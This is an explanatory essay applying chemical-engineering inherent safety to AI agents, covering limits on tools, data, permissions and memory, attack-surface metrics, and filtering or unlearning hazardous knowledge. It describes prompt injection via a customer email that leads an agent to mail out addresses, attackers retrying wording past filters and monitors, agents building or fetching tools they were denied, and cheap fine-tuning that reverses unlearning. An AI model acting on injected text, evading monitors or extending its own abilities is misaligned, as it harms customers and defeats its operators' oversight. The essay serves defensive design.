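# Minimizing hazardous inventory in AI deployments by limiting abilities, access, permissions and memory

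## The rule from chemical plants and its AI counterpart

Inherent safety is the safety a system gains when its designers remove or reduce a hazard instead of guarding against it. Chemical engineers developed the idea in the late 1970s for plants that process flammable and toxic materials. They usually state it as the rule that a plant cannot leak material it does not contain. The amount of dangerous material in a plant at any moment is called its inventory.

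An AI system in use also has an inventory: the model's abilities, the programs and data it can access, the actions it is allowed to take and whatever it keeps from earlier sessions. Developers can shrink this inventory before deployment, or leave it as it is and add controls, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output or having people review its work. The two approaches give different kinds of assurance, a difference the chemical industry learned through accidents.

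### Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in the north of England, made caprolactam, the raw material of nylon 6. One step of the process blew air through liquid cyclohexane, a hydrocarbon much like petrol, at 155°C and under pressure. In March 1974 the staff found a crack in the fifth of six reactors, removed it and connected the fourth and sixth with a makeshift 20-inch pipe. On Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way, leaving two openings 28 inches wide. The escaping liquid formed a cloud of vapour, which reached a flame and exploded. The official Court of Inquiry estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 15 to 45 tons of TNT (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975). It killed 28 people at the works, 18 of them in the control room, and injured another 36. The toll would have been much higher on an ordinary working day. The explosion also damaged 1,821 houses.

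The amount of cyclohexane that escaped is still disputed. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, lists 40 to 60 tonnes, while The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives 10 to 15. Either way, the plant held far more than it lost. Its six reactors together contained about 145 tonnes, because only about 6 percent of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass. To convert one tonne, the plant had to send about 17 tonnes through the reactors (1 ÷ 0.06) and recycle the other 16. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz called these repeat trips "free rides" and thought such processes inefficient as well as hazardous.

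The site also stored 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, none of it licensed, but the Court found that this had no effect on the disaster. The danger came from hot liquid under pressure behind a weak pipe, so anyone who had simply counted everything on the premises would have focused on the wrong tanks.

The Court's main lesson from the pipe was that any modification should meet the same standards as the original plant. It also observed that money spent on making the original plant safer might often do more good than elaborate safety systems. But according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, the Court and most commentators did not think of holding less hazardous material.

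Kletz, then a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, gave a 1977 lecture on reducing hazardous inventory and published it in May 1978 as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer, quotes the paper at length in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Kletz complained that designers had given "no conscious thought to the size of the inventory" and had accepted whatever the design required. He wanted a low inventory to be one of the aims of a new design, since people who tried to reduce it might find that they often could. He did not want to ban large inventories, and he was sure that good engineers could control them where they were essential.

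### Removing a hazard and guarding it

Kletz illustrates the difference with fire. A water spray is an active measure. Someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive because it works without anyone starting it, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherently safer course is to use a material that does not burn. Hendershot adds a class of procedural measures, such as operating rules and training. He distinguishes inherent measures from the rest because nobody can defeat them without changing the process itself.

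Engineers usually list four strategies for getting there.

- Minimize: hold less of the hazardous material. A long thin tube can sometimes replace a pot-shaped reactor. In theory a tube with a 5 cm bore can carry 20,000 tonnes a year, a leak can run no faster than its cross-section allows, and closing one valve stops it.
- Substitute: use something less dangerous. One way to purify helium is to pass it over very cold carbon, which can explode if enough oxygen has got into the gas. Silica gel does the job less efficiently and cannot burn.
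- Moderate: keep the material but in a milder form. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a companion article on inherent safety, give the example of loading pellets instead of fine powder, which makes a dust explosion less likely.
- Simplify: take out complexity the process does not need. A plant on several floors can feed its vessels by gravity, and then it has no pump to leak.

Minimizing has the clearest record of the strategies. The toxic gas that escaped at Bhopal in 1984 was methyl isocyanate, an intermediate that the plant stored for convenience. *Chemical Processing* estimates that if the plant had used it as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Within a year, many companies had cut or eliminated their stocks of such intermediates.

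Advocates of the rule concede that it has limits. Hendershot points out that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that sometimes the dangerous property is the useful one, as with petrol, which has to burn to work as a fuel. AI has the same difficulty, since an assistant that can send mail on its owner's behalf can also send the wrong mail.

### What an AI deployment holds

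A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers adjust by training it on large amounts of writing. On its own, a model can only produce text. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools over several steps. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a file, sends a message or issues a refund.

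An online shop might use an agent to answer its customers' email. The agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model the task and a list of tools, and the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to look up an order. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and returns the longer text to the model, which then writes its next request. Only the program acts, so a limit built into it holds regardless of what the model writes.

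A well-known weakness of this arrangement is that the shop's instructions, the customer's email and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as text, and the model may confuse one with another. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a customer could send an email telling the agent to forward a hundred other customers' addresses to an outside mailbox, and the agent might do it.

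The hazardous inventory of an AI deployment is everything it holds that could contribute to serious harm. It has six parts.

| Part of the inventory | In the shop's agent | What a leak would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities in the weights | Writing polite replies, but also code, and whatever else the training text taught | The model puts a dangerous ability to use, for instance by giving a stranger working attack code |
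| Tools | Looking up orders, sending mail, issuing refunds | The agent calls a tool for a purpose the shop never intended |
| Data | Customers' names, addresses and purchases | The data reach someone with no right to them |
| Network access | Connections to the mail server, the order database and perhaps the open web | Private material goes out to an outside machine, or hostile text comes in from one |
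| Permissions | Refunds of up to £50 without a person's approval | The system lets through an action that nobody at the shop wanted |
| Stored memory | Notes on earlier conversations | One customer's details surface in another's session, or a planted instruction takes effect weeks later |

Tools and permissions are separate entries because the same refund tool can have a limit of £50 or £5,000. Most serious leaks require several entries together. Stealing addresses, for example, requires the data, a tool that sends mail and an outside connection, and it fails if any of them is missing. A count alone can mislead, as with the storage tanks at Flixborough, because twenty tools that read the public catalogue probably add less danger than one that sends mail.

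### "Cannot" and "will not"

Developers commonly make a model safer by training it to decline harmful requests. The trained model refuses most of them, but the knowledge needed to answer them is still in its weights. People can sometimes extract that knowledge with a cleverly worded request or, if they have a copy of the model, with a little further training. Refusal training is therefore an added safeguard that controls a hazard without removing it.

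A relief valve on a chemical tank works the same way. It opens when the pressure passes a set point, but the chemical stays in the tank, and the valve helps only if the pressure rises roughly as its designer expected. Murphy and Ackroyd describe a case in which it did not. The reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida normally ran at 50 pounds per square inch and had a rupture disc, a single-use relief device, set to burst at 400. In December 2007 an unwanted second reaction began. By the time the pressure reached 400, it was too late to regain control, and within seconds the vessel, rated to 600, exploded and killed four people.

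The claim that a system cannot do something is about how it is built, so a reviewer can check it by reading the configuration, without predicting what the model will do. If the shop's program contains no refund function and holds no key to the payment service, no email can get a refund out of that program. Saying that a system will not do something is a forecast about its behaviour, and the tests that support it cover only a tiny share of the inputs the system might receive.

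That assurance fails if the same agent can also use a web browser in which a manager has stayed logged in to the payment site, because the agent can then issue refunds by a route that was not on the list. Hendershot's caution about particular hazards applies here. A claim that an agent cannot do something is useful only if it specifies the action and covers every route to it.

Many limits fall between the two. The shop might keep the payment key out of the deployment, or have the payment service reject refunds above £50. It might run a monitor that flags odd refunds, or ask staff to look through them each evening. Hendershot treats such categories as points along a spectrum and thinks the label hardly matters if the design is good. For AI the label seems to matter more, because each step along the spectrum adds something that has to work when it is needed, and the last two steps also depend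 on a monitor or staff detecting the odd refunds.

Where a limit does sit firmly in the program, it can support a simple bound. If no single action can cost more than $c$, and the program allows at most $n$ actions a day, then

$$\text{loss per day} \le n \times c$$

whatever the model decides to do. Twenty refunds of at most £50 come to £1,000. A cap on each refund without a cap on their number would bound very little, since an agent can issue refunds all night. The formula is silent about other harms, such as a leaked address list.

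### An earlier transfer to machine learning

The idea of applying inherent safety to machine learning is about a decade old. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defined safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected harm, which an analyst can calculate when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities.

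His subject was the predictive model, a function $h$ that turns a set of features $x$ into a prediction of some outcome $y$. A lender's model, for example, takes an applicant's records and predicts whether the applicant will repay. Training searches a class of candidate functions, $\mathcal{H}$, for the one with the smallest average error on $m$ past examples:

$$\text{average error of } h = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

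Here $L$ measures how far a prediction is from the truth. A low average $L$ on the training examples gives little assurance if the cases in deployment differ from those examples or are of a kind that had few examples. A complex model may have learned a pattern that holds only in the training data, and its users would have trouble detecting this.

Varshney illustrated inherently safe design with an airship, whose builders can leave out the hydrogen instead of keeping it and installing equipment to stop it igniting. He argued that the machine learning counterpart of leaving out the hydrogen is to insist on models that people can interpret, so that they can find and remove quirks, and to exclude features that do not cause the outcome. This may reduce accuracy on standard tests. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) kept this comparison and specified that explaining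 a complex model after the fact does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

Both papers also apply three other engineering strategies to machine learning. Safety reserves become a limit on how far a model's performance may fall below that of the best attainable model under the least favourable assumptions. Safe failure becomes an option to withhold a prediction and pass the case to a person. Procedural safeguards include public audit and software that warns inexperienced users.

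Varshney locates the hazard in the decision rule and proposes narrowing $\mathcal{H}$, the set of rules that training may choose from. Most limits on an agent's inventory leave the rule as opaque as it was and instead restrict its inputs (data and stored memory) and what its outputs can trigger (through tools and permissions). This is more practical for language models, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights as a decision rule, and a strict test of interpretability would exclude nearly every agent in use. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights is the inventory limit closest to Varshney's proposal, because it changes the rule $h$ itself.

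### Where the analogy is weak

Draining a tank rids the plant of what was in it, but knowledge is harder to remove. If developers keep a subject out of one model, it remains in other models, in textbooks and on the web, and an agent with a search tool can look it up. Small quantities can also be more dangerous in AI deployments. Kletz's ideal of holding "so little that it hardly matters if it all leaks out" makes sense for cyclohexane but not for an administrator's password, where a dozen characters may be the whole hazard.

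A tank doesn't refill itself either, but an agent that can run code may be able to write the tool its designers left out, download one, or ask another agent that has it. A complete inventory therefore has to include what the system could build or fetch. People also change plants after the safety analysis, as they did when they fitted the Flixborough pipe, and an operator who hurriedly connects a new tool to an agent is making the same kind of change. An agent, however, can also add to its own abilities without any person deciding that it should.

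The greatest difference is probably that chemicals have no intentions. The Department of Employment report discusses at length whether a smaller pipe failed first and brought the bypass down. The Court rejected this explanation because it required a series of mostly improbable and nearly all independent events, which it compared to stacking ten billiard balls. That reasoning is sound for accidents, since ten independent steps with a one-in-ten chance each will coincide about once in ten billion tries. It fails against an attacker, because the attacker arranges the steps. Someone who emails the shop's agent can try again every day and look for wording that gets past the filter, the model and the monitor together. No wording can make the agent use a tool it doesn't have, but removing the tool gives the attacker a reason to look for the browser where the manager forgot to log out.

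## Measuring how much behaviour a safety analysis must cover

An agent's behaviour space is the set of action sequences and outcomes that a safety analysis must treat as possible. A limit on the hazardous inventory helps to the extent that it shrinks this set. Four measures are useful for comparing limits: the number of tool sequences the agent could produce, the number of possible interactions between its parts, the harmful outcomes it could reach, and the strength of the safety claim that the limit supports.

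Suppose the online shop turns its email agent into a refund assistant with 40 tools. The assistant can take up to 10 steps in a session, open any of 1,000,000 customer records and keep notes from one session to the next. A typical request needs one record, the customer's own, and four tools, which look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund and send a reply.

### Tool sequences

If each step is one tool call, the assistant has 40 choices at each of 10 steps, or four if it has only the four necessary tools.

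$$40^{10} \approx 10^{16} \qquad\qquad 4^{10} \approx 10^{6}$$

A reviewer checking one sequence per second would need 12 days for the smaller set and about 330 million years for the larger one.

These sums leave out each call's arguments, the details the agent passes to the tool. If every call also names one of a million records, each step offers 40 million choices instead of 40.

| Tools | Records | Tool sequences | Sequences if each call names a record |
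|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000,000 | $10^{16}$ | $10^{76}$ |
| 40 | 1 | $10^{16}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | $10^{6}$ | $10^{66}$ |
| 4 | 1 | $10^{6}$ | $10^{6}$ |

By this count, restricting the records reduces the number of behaviours far more than restricting the tools does. But the count depends partly on how finely the analyst distinguishes behaviours. It treats opening Mrs Smith's record and then Mr Jones's as different from opening them in the reverse order, though a sensible analyst would group the two. The count can also be too low. The reply tool accepts any text, so even the smallest version of the assistant has many more than a million behaviours.

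Lasting memory makes the sequences longer, because a note from one session can affect what the agent does in the next. Two linked sessions form one 20-step sequence, and with 40 tools there are about $10^{32}$ possible sequences of that length.

### Interactions between parts

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding warnings and safeguards cannot make a complex system safe, and that the added complexity may help create new kinds of accident. He described such systems along two dimensions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned and unexpected ways, which lead to events that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly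 affects others.

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, four failures combined there. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them separately.

Possible interactions grow faster than parts because each new part can interact with every part already there. With $n$ parts, the number of pairs is

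$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so cutting the refund assistant from 40 tools to 4 reduces the pairs from 780 to 6. The tools fall by a factor of 10 and the pairs by a factor of 130. Larger groups fall even faster. An accident that needs four tools to interact, as Three Mile Island needed four failures, could involve any of 91,390 groups in the full assistant and only one in the small version. Most of these combinations are surely harmless, but somebody has to look at them to know that.

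Perrow thought that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign systems that are complex, tightly coupled and potentially catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues accept his two dimensions, complexity and coupling, but find his conclusion too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds parts. Added parts can themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Removing hazards and loosening the connections between parts can make a system safer without making it more complex. Adding a monitor to watch all 40 of an agent's tools likewise adds a part, and the safety analysis must then cover 40 new pairs of parts.

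Agents can cause harm by combining parts that each work as designed. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested skills, which are reusable packages of procedures that an agent can call on. One set of tests paired a skill that only finds things, such as files, with a skill that acts on whatever the agent gives it. The skills caused almost no harm when used alone, but together they caused a harmful change in the simulated environment in up to 33.6 percent of trials. In another set, advisory notes from one skill raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7 to 27.0 percent. These scenarios were designed to bring out bad combinations, so the rates don't indicate how often harm would occur in ordinary use, but they show that reviewing skills one at a time can miss most of the danger.

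The number of pairs also affects how well a designer can forbid the bad ones. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway outside the model that tracks the types of action in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential documents and sending external email. Muruaga proves that no sequence the gateway admits can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that it processes requests one at a time and the list of forbidden combinations is complete. A person can probably check six pairs thoroughly in an afternoon, but it is much harder to be confident that a list drawn from 780 pairs is complete, especially since Perrow worried about the interactions nobody had thought of.

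### Reachable harms

A harmful outcome is reachable if some sequence of permitted actions leads to it, however unlikely the model is to choose it. The full refund assistant might be able to mail out a million customers' addresses, delete orders or change prices, depending on what its other 36 tools do. The version with four tools and one record can still issue a wrong refund, send a false or offensive reply and leave a misleading note in its memory.

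The counts can fall sharply while this set hardly changes. Suppose one of the 40 tools runs any program the model writes, and the shop keeps it among the final four because it is useful for calculating partial refunds. The assistant still has about a million tool sequences and six pairs. But this tool's argument is a whole program, which can copy every customer record in a loop or do what most of the 36 removed tools did, if the machine that runs it can connect to the same services and has the same passwords. One call can now contain any number of actions, so the 10-step limit no longer bounds what the assistant can do. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) give unrestricted code executors as their example of inherently unsafe agents.

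An analyst also needs to estimate how bad the reachable harms are. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, suggest imagining, for each thing the AI controls, that a human adversary has taken over the AI component and is trying to do as much damage as possible. The estimate depends heavily on which other protections the analyst assumes will hold. In the paper's example of a component that controls cooling at a nuclear plant, the worst case is a lost day of production if the backup cooling works, the loss of the core if it fails, and harm to millions of people if the containment fails as well.

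### Why removing a tool requires no forecast

Removing a tool supports a claim that is true whatever the model does. Let $T$ be a set of tools, and let $R(T)$ be the set of outcomes that some sequence of calls to those tools can produce in a fixed environment. If $T'$ is a smaller set taken from $T$, then every sequence that uses only tools in $T'$ is also a possible sequence for an agent with all of $T$. It follows that

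$$T' \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; R(T') \subseteq R(T)$$

In a fixed environment, removing a tool cannot make any new outcome reachable, a property called monotonicity. This holds whether the model is new, confused or completely controlled by an attacker.

Muruaga proves a related result for agents that delegate work. A gateway gives each sub-agent only the rights that both its parent and its own role have. It also gives each resource a damage score and each agent a damage budget. A sub-agent can then never reach a resource that its parent could not, as long as it inherits the record of how much of the budget the delegation chain has already used. Otherwise, a parent that had used up its budget could get a new one by delegating.

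Forecasting the model's choices is much harder. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. They consider an agent instructed to simulate a program and delete everything if, and only if, the program finishes. A method that worked for every agent could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which would solve the halting problem, and that is known to be impossible.

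The result is less discouraging than it sounds because it concerns arbitrary agents with unlimited time. An agent limited to 10 steps of limited length has a finite, though enormous, number of behaviours. The result also doesn't apply to actions the agent has no way to take.

Monotonicity does not guarantee that harm becomes less likely. Xie and colleagues express the risk of a path through several skills as

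$$r = a \times q$$

where $a$ is the probability that the agent takes the path and $q$ is the probability that the path, once taken, ends in harm. Removing a tool reduces $a$ to zero for every path that uses it. But the agent still has a task to finish, so it may take the remaining paths more often, and some of those may be worse.

The safest tool may be the one that the shop removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the refund assistant consults the policy checker before 90 percent of its refunds, and that it gets 1 percent of the checked refunds wrong and 10 percent of the unchecked ones. The overall error rate is

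$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%$$

Without the checker, the probability of a wrong refund rises to 10 percent, about five times what it was. The set of reachable harms has not grown, because wrong refunds were already possible with the checker.

Monotonicity holds only if the environment stays fixed, a condition that is easy to overlook. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) warns that uninstalling security software can reduce a system's exposure to attack without making the system safer. Security software restrains other programs, so removing it changes the environment and may allow outcomes it used to block. Before relying on monotonicity, an analyst has to check that the part being removed only gave the agent options and did not also restrain something else.

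### Proofs, bounds and tests

Designers can have stronger evidence for one limit than for another, even when both leave the same harms possible. The strongest evidence is a proof that the limit holds for every input, which designers can get by leaving a tool out of the system.

If an evaluator samples 3,000 ordinary sessions and finds no wrong refunds, the true rate is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence (3 ÷ 3,000). This statistical bound holds only if future sessions resemble the sampled ones and sessions are independent of each other, which is doubtful for an assistant with lasting memory.

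A test result shows only how the system did on the cases tested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, propose reporting the share of test scenarios in which an agent takes an action that violates policy, along with a confidence interval. They also suggest running each scenario several times and counting it as a failure if any run fails, which is a good precaution because an attacker can try more than once. But the confidence interval describes only chance variation within the chosen scenarios, so it doesn't account for attacks the testers never imagined.

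*Bounded Agents* combines proofs with tests. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results would not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. In AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks and attacks, the gateway reduced the rate of data theft from 75–100 percent to zero in all four domains. It also blocked all 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent, another public collection. If those cases were a random sample of future attacks, the failure rate would be below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, but attackers do not choose their attacks at random.

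The proof covers attacks nobody has tried yet, but only those that depend on a listed combination. Other harms were harder to stop. With an added check that each action fits the declared task, destructive actions still succeeded in 4.0 percent of cases, down from 38.6 percent, and manipulation in 12.1 percent, down from 90.5 percent. Some of the attacks that still succeeded were probably single actions that the task allowed.

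### Attack surfaces in ordinary software

Security researchers were measuring systems' exposure to attack long before AI agents existed. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. For Windows, they listed 20 features that attackers had often used, gave each a weight and added up the weights. By this measure, Windows Server 2003 had a smaller attack surface than Windows 2000 or XP, as expected. But the method was hard to repeat on other systems because it depended on experts who knew the history of attacks on the system being measured.

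*A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) replaced the list of past attacks with three kinds of resource. Methods are the functions through which data enter or leave the system, channels are its connections, and data are items, such as files, that persist between runs and that an outsider can also read or write. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) is a journal version. The three kinds correspond quite well to an agent's tools, its network access, and its data and stored memory, but the scheme has no counterpart to the abilities in a model's weights.

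Each resource $r$ gets a score, which is the damage $d_r$ an attacker could do with it divided by the effort $e_r$ needed to gain access to it. The attack surface is then three sums, one each for the methods $M$, the channels $C$ and the data items $I$:

$$\left(\sum_{r \in M} \frac{d_r}{e_r},\;\; \sum_{r \in C} \frac{d_r}{e_r},\;\; \sum_{r \in I} \frac{d_r}{e_r}\right)$$

For two programs that serve files over a network, the results were (312.99, 1.00, 18.90) for ProFTPD and (392.33, 1.00, 17.60) for Wu-FTPD. Neither is better on every count, so ProFTPD is the better choice for someone worried about an intruder gaining control of the machine, and Wu-FTPD for someone worried about the stored files.

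According to a monotonicity theorem in the paper, exposing additional resources in a system, everything else being equal, adds potential attacks and removes none. A potential attack is any run in which data enter or leave the system, so the theorem is about opportunities for attack rather than successful break-ins.

Adding up scores can give strange results. Manadhata and colleagues compare a system with 1,000 entry points that each score 1 to a system with a single entry point that scores 999. The first system has the larger total, although they agree that it is intuitively more secure. They avoid the problem by comparing only similar systems.

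Even so, a weighted sum improves on a plain count if the weights are accurate. If the refund assistant's code tool scores 999 and the other 39 tools score 1 each, removing 36 of the ordinary tools lowers the total from 1,038 to 1,002. The score's drop of about 3.5 percent is much closer to the change in what the assistant can do than the 90 percent drop in the number of tools.

The weights come from judgement, however. Manadhata and colleagues found support for their choice of factors in a survey of 20 system administrators and in 110 Microsoft security bulletins, but they had not yet compared their totals with real attacks.

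### Measures proposed for agents

Several recent proposals adapt these ideas to AI. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses a risk-weighted count of the tools an agent can see. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an open-source agent, adds up a product of four factors over $n$ points of exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = p_1 s_1 g_1 t_1 + \dots + p_n s_n g_n t_n$$

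For each point $i$, $p_i$ is the measured probability that an attack on it succeeds, $s_i$ is the importance of what it affects, $g_i$ is the privilege the attacker gains and $t_i$ is how long the opening lasts. Manadhata and colleagues had set the probability to 1 for every point, because vulnerabilities are hard to predict. Measuring it makes the total more realistic, but also makes the total depend on the attacker the testers had in mind, so a more skilful attacker would raise it even if the system stayed the same.

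Dehghantanha and Homayoun measure distance instead. The analyst draws a graph of the stages in the agent's work, with an arrow wherever one stage can influence another. If $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs and $\Pi$ the set of privileged actions, the privilege-escalation distance is the length of the shortest route between them:

$$\text{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\; \pi \in \Pi} \text{dist}(u, \pi)$$

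In the refund assistant, a customer's email influences the model and the model calls the refund tool, so the distance is 2. Requiring a person to approve each refund makes it 3. Removing the 36 unnecessary tools instead leaves the distance at 2, because the assistant still needs the refund tool, even though the removal closes many other routes to harm. The measure is better suited to finding the weakest route than to showing how much a limit achieves. By default it also counts every step equally, although a tired employee clicking "approve" may be much easier to get past than a fixed limit at the payment service.

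An agent can cause harm through other agents as well as directly. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines an agent's direct blast radius as the greatest distance between any two actions it can take itself, where distance measures how different the actions are. The effective radius also includes what the agent can bring about through its influence on others. For one agent in the worked example, the direct radius is about 0.055 and the effective radius is about 0.219, four times as large, so a review of that agent's own permissions would have seriously understated its reach. Oddly, because the definition compares actions only with each other, an agent whose only possible action is deleting the customer database has a direct radius of zero.

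## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a passage of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\log p_1 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

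where $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually stood in position $i$. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A model that has read many virology papers predicts new ones well, so researchers often use the loss on a subject as a rough measure of what a model knows about it.

Pretraining text comes largely from the web, so a business that wants a model only to answer email gets one that was also trained on text about viruses and computer break-ins. Developers can leave such subjects out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge afterwards. The choice matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on text they choose. If a little fine-tuning restores the model's knowledge of a subject, most of that knowledge was probably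 still in the model.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is extra training meant to remove a subject from a finished model. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the weights until text on the unwanted subject produces something like random noise in the model's internal signals, while keeping the signals for other text the same. Another, negative preference optimization (NPO), penalizes the model for giving its old answers on that subject.

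Both can look successful until somebody fine-tunes the model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a test of NPO on Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. NPO reduced the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology related to weapons, to 26 percent, about the same as guessing. Three passes of fine-tuning on samples of the removed material raised it to 51 percent.

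An attacker may not even need text on the subject to recover the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an RMU-treated model on as few as 10 unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous abilities. Researchers also restored accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning, by editing the model's internal signals without changing its weights. Unlearning therefore seems to hide knowledge more than it removes it, which makes it an added safeguard, like refusal training. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared unlearning methods and found that the knowledge returned under all of them after enough fine-tuning, and that they differed only in how long this took.

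### Filtering whole documents

Developers can instead leave the text out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a three-step filter that removes weapons-related biology.

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the subject and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. About 92 percent of documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training set.
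3. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material. Documents above a threshold stay out.

The whole procedure took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, so they tested the models on a version that hides the alternative answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on general knowledge did not visibly drop.

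The attack fine-tuned the models with 305 million tokens of text on the missing subject over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, which an ordinary user might do for innocent reasons, did not teach the filtered models the missing subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the internal signals harmful text produces.

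O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of work, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100 for an attacker who already has suitable text. The text may be the expensive part, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce and are only a fairly harmless substitute for actual hazardous material.

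Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn to predict the amino acids in a protein instead of the words in a sentence. Most of the sequences are freely available in public databases. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then scored them by the rank correlation between their predictions of mutation effects and laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest size, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the ordinary model and by only 0.071 for the filtered one. Both gained about 0.23 on other proteins, so the filter mainly affected viral proteins.

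Leaving the proteins out was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. This took less than half an exaFLOP ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 exaFLOPs at 3 billion. Even the highest figure would cost less than $80 in rented chip time.

### Filtering single tokens

When a long article contains a few dangerous sentences, a document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep those sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from English documents that contained a few French phrases, so a model can evidently learn from short passages within a document.

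Rathi and Radford therefore filtered tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. Developers can then apply loss masking or removal to the medical tokens. Loss masking keeps the tokens in the model's context but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also excludes them from the loss, but replaces each one with a blank placeholder so that the model never sees the original token.

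They measured the effect as a share of computing:

$$r = \frac{\text{computing an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss on the subject}}{\text{computing used for the full training}}$$

An $r$ of 1 means the filter had no effect. For the largest models (1.8 billion parameters), $r$ was about 1/30 with document filtering and about 1/7,000 with token removal. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Scores fell slightly in biology, the closest subject that the filter was meant to preserve, but did not fall in other sciences or the humanities.

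After refusal training, the models with token removal declined medical questions twice as often as the ordinary model, despite the worry that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognize it well enough to decline questions about it. The document-filtered model did much worse, declining harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

The model with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU-treated model to catch up with the ordinary model. The model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many as the RMU-treated model, a far smaller gap than O'Brien and colleagues found between filtering and their post-training safeguards.

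### Confining a subject to parameters that developers delete

Filters depend on accurate labels, which are hard to get for billions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are relevant. Their own method, which reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, tolerates more labeling mistakes.

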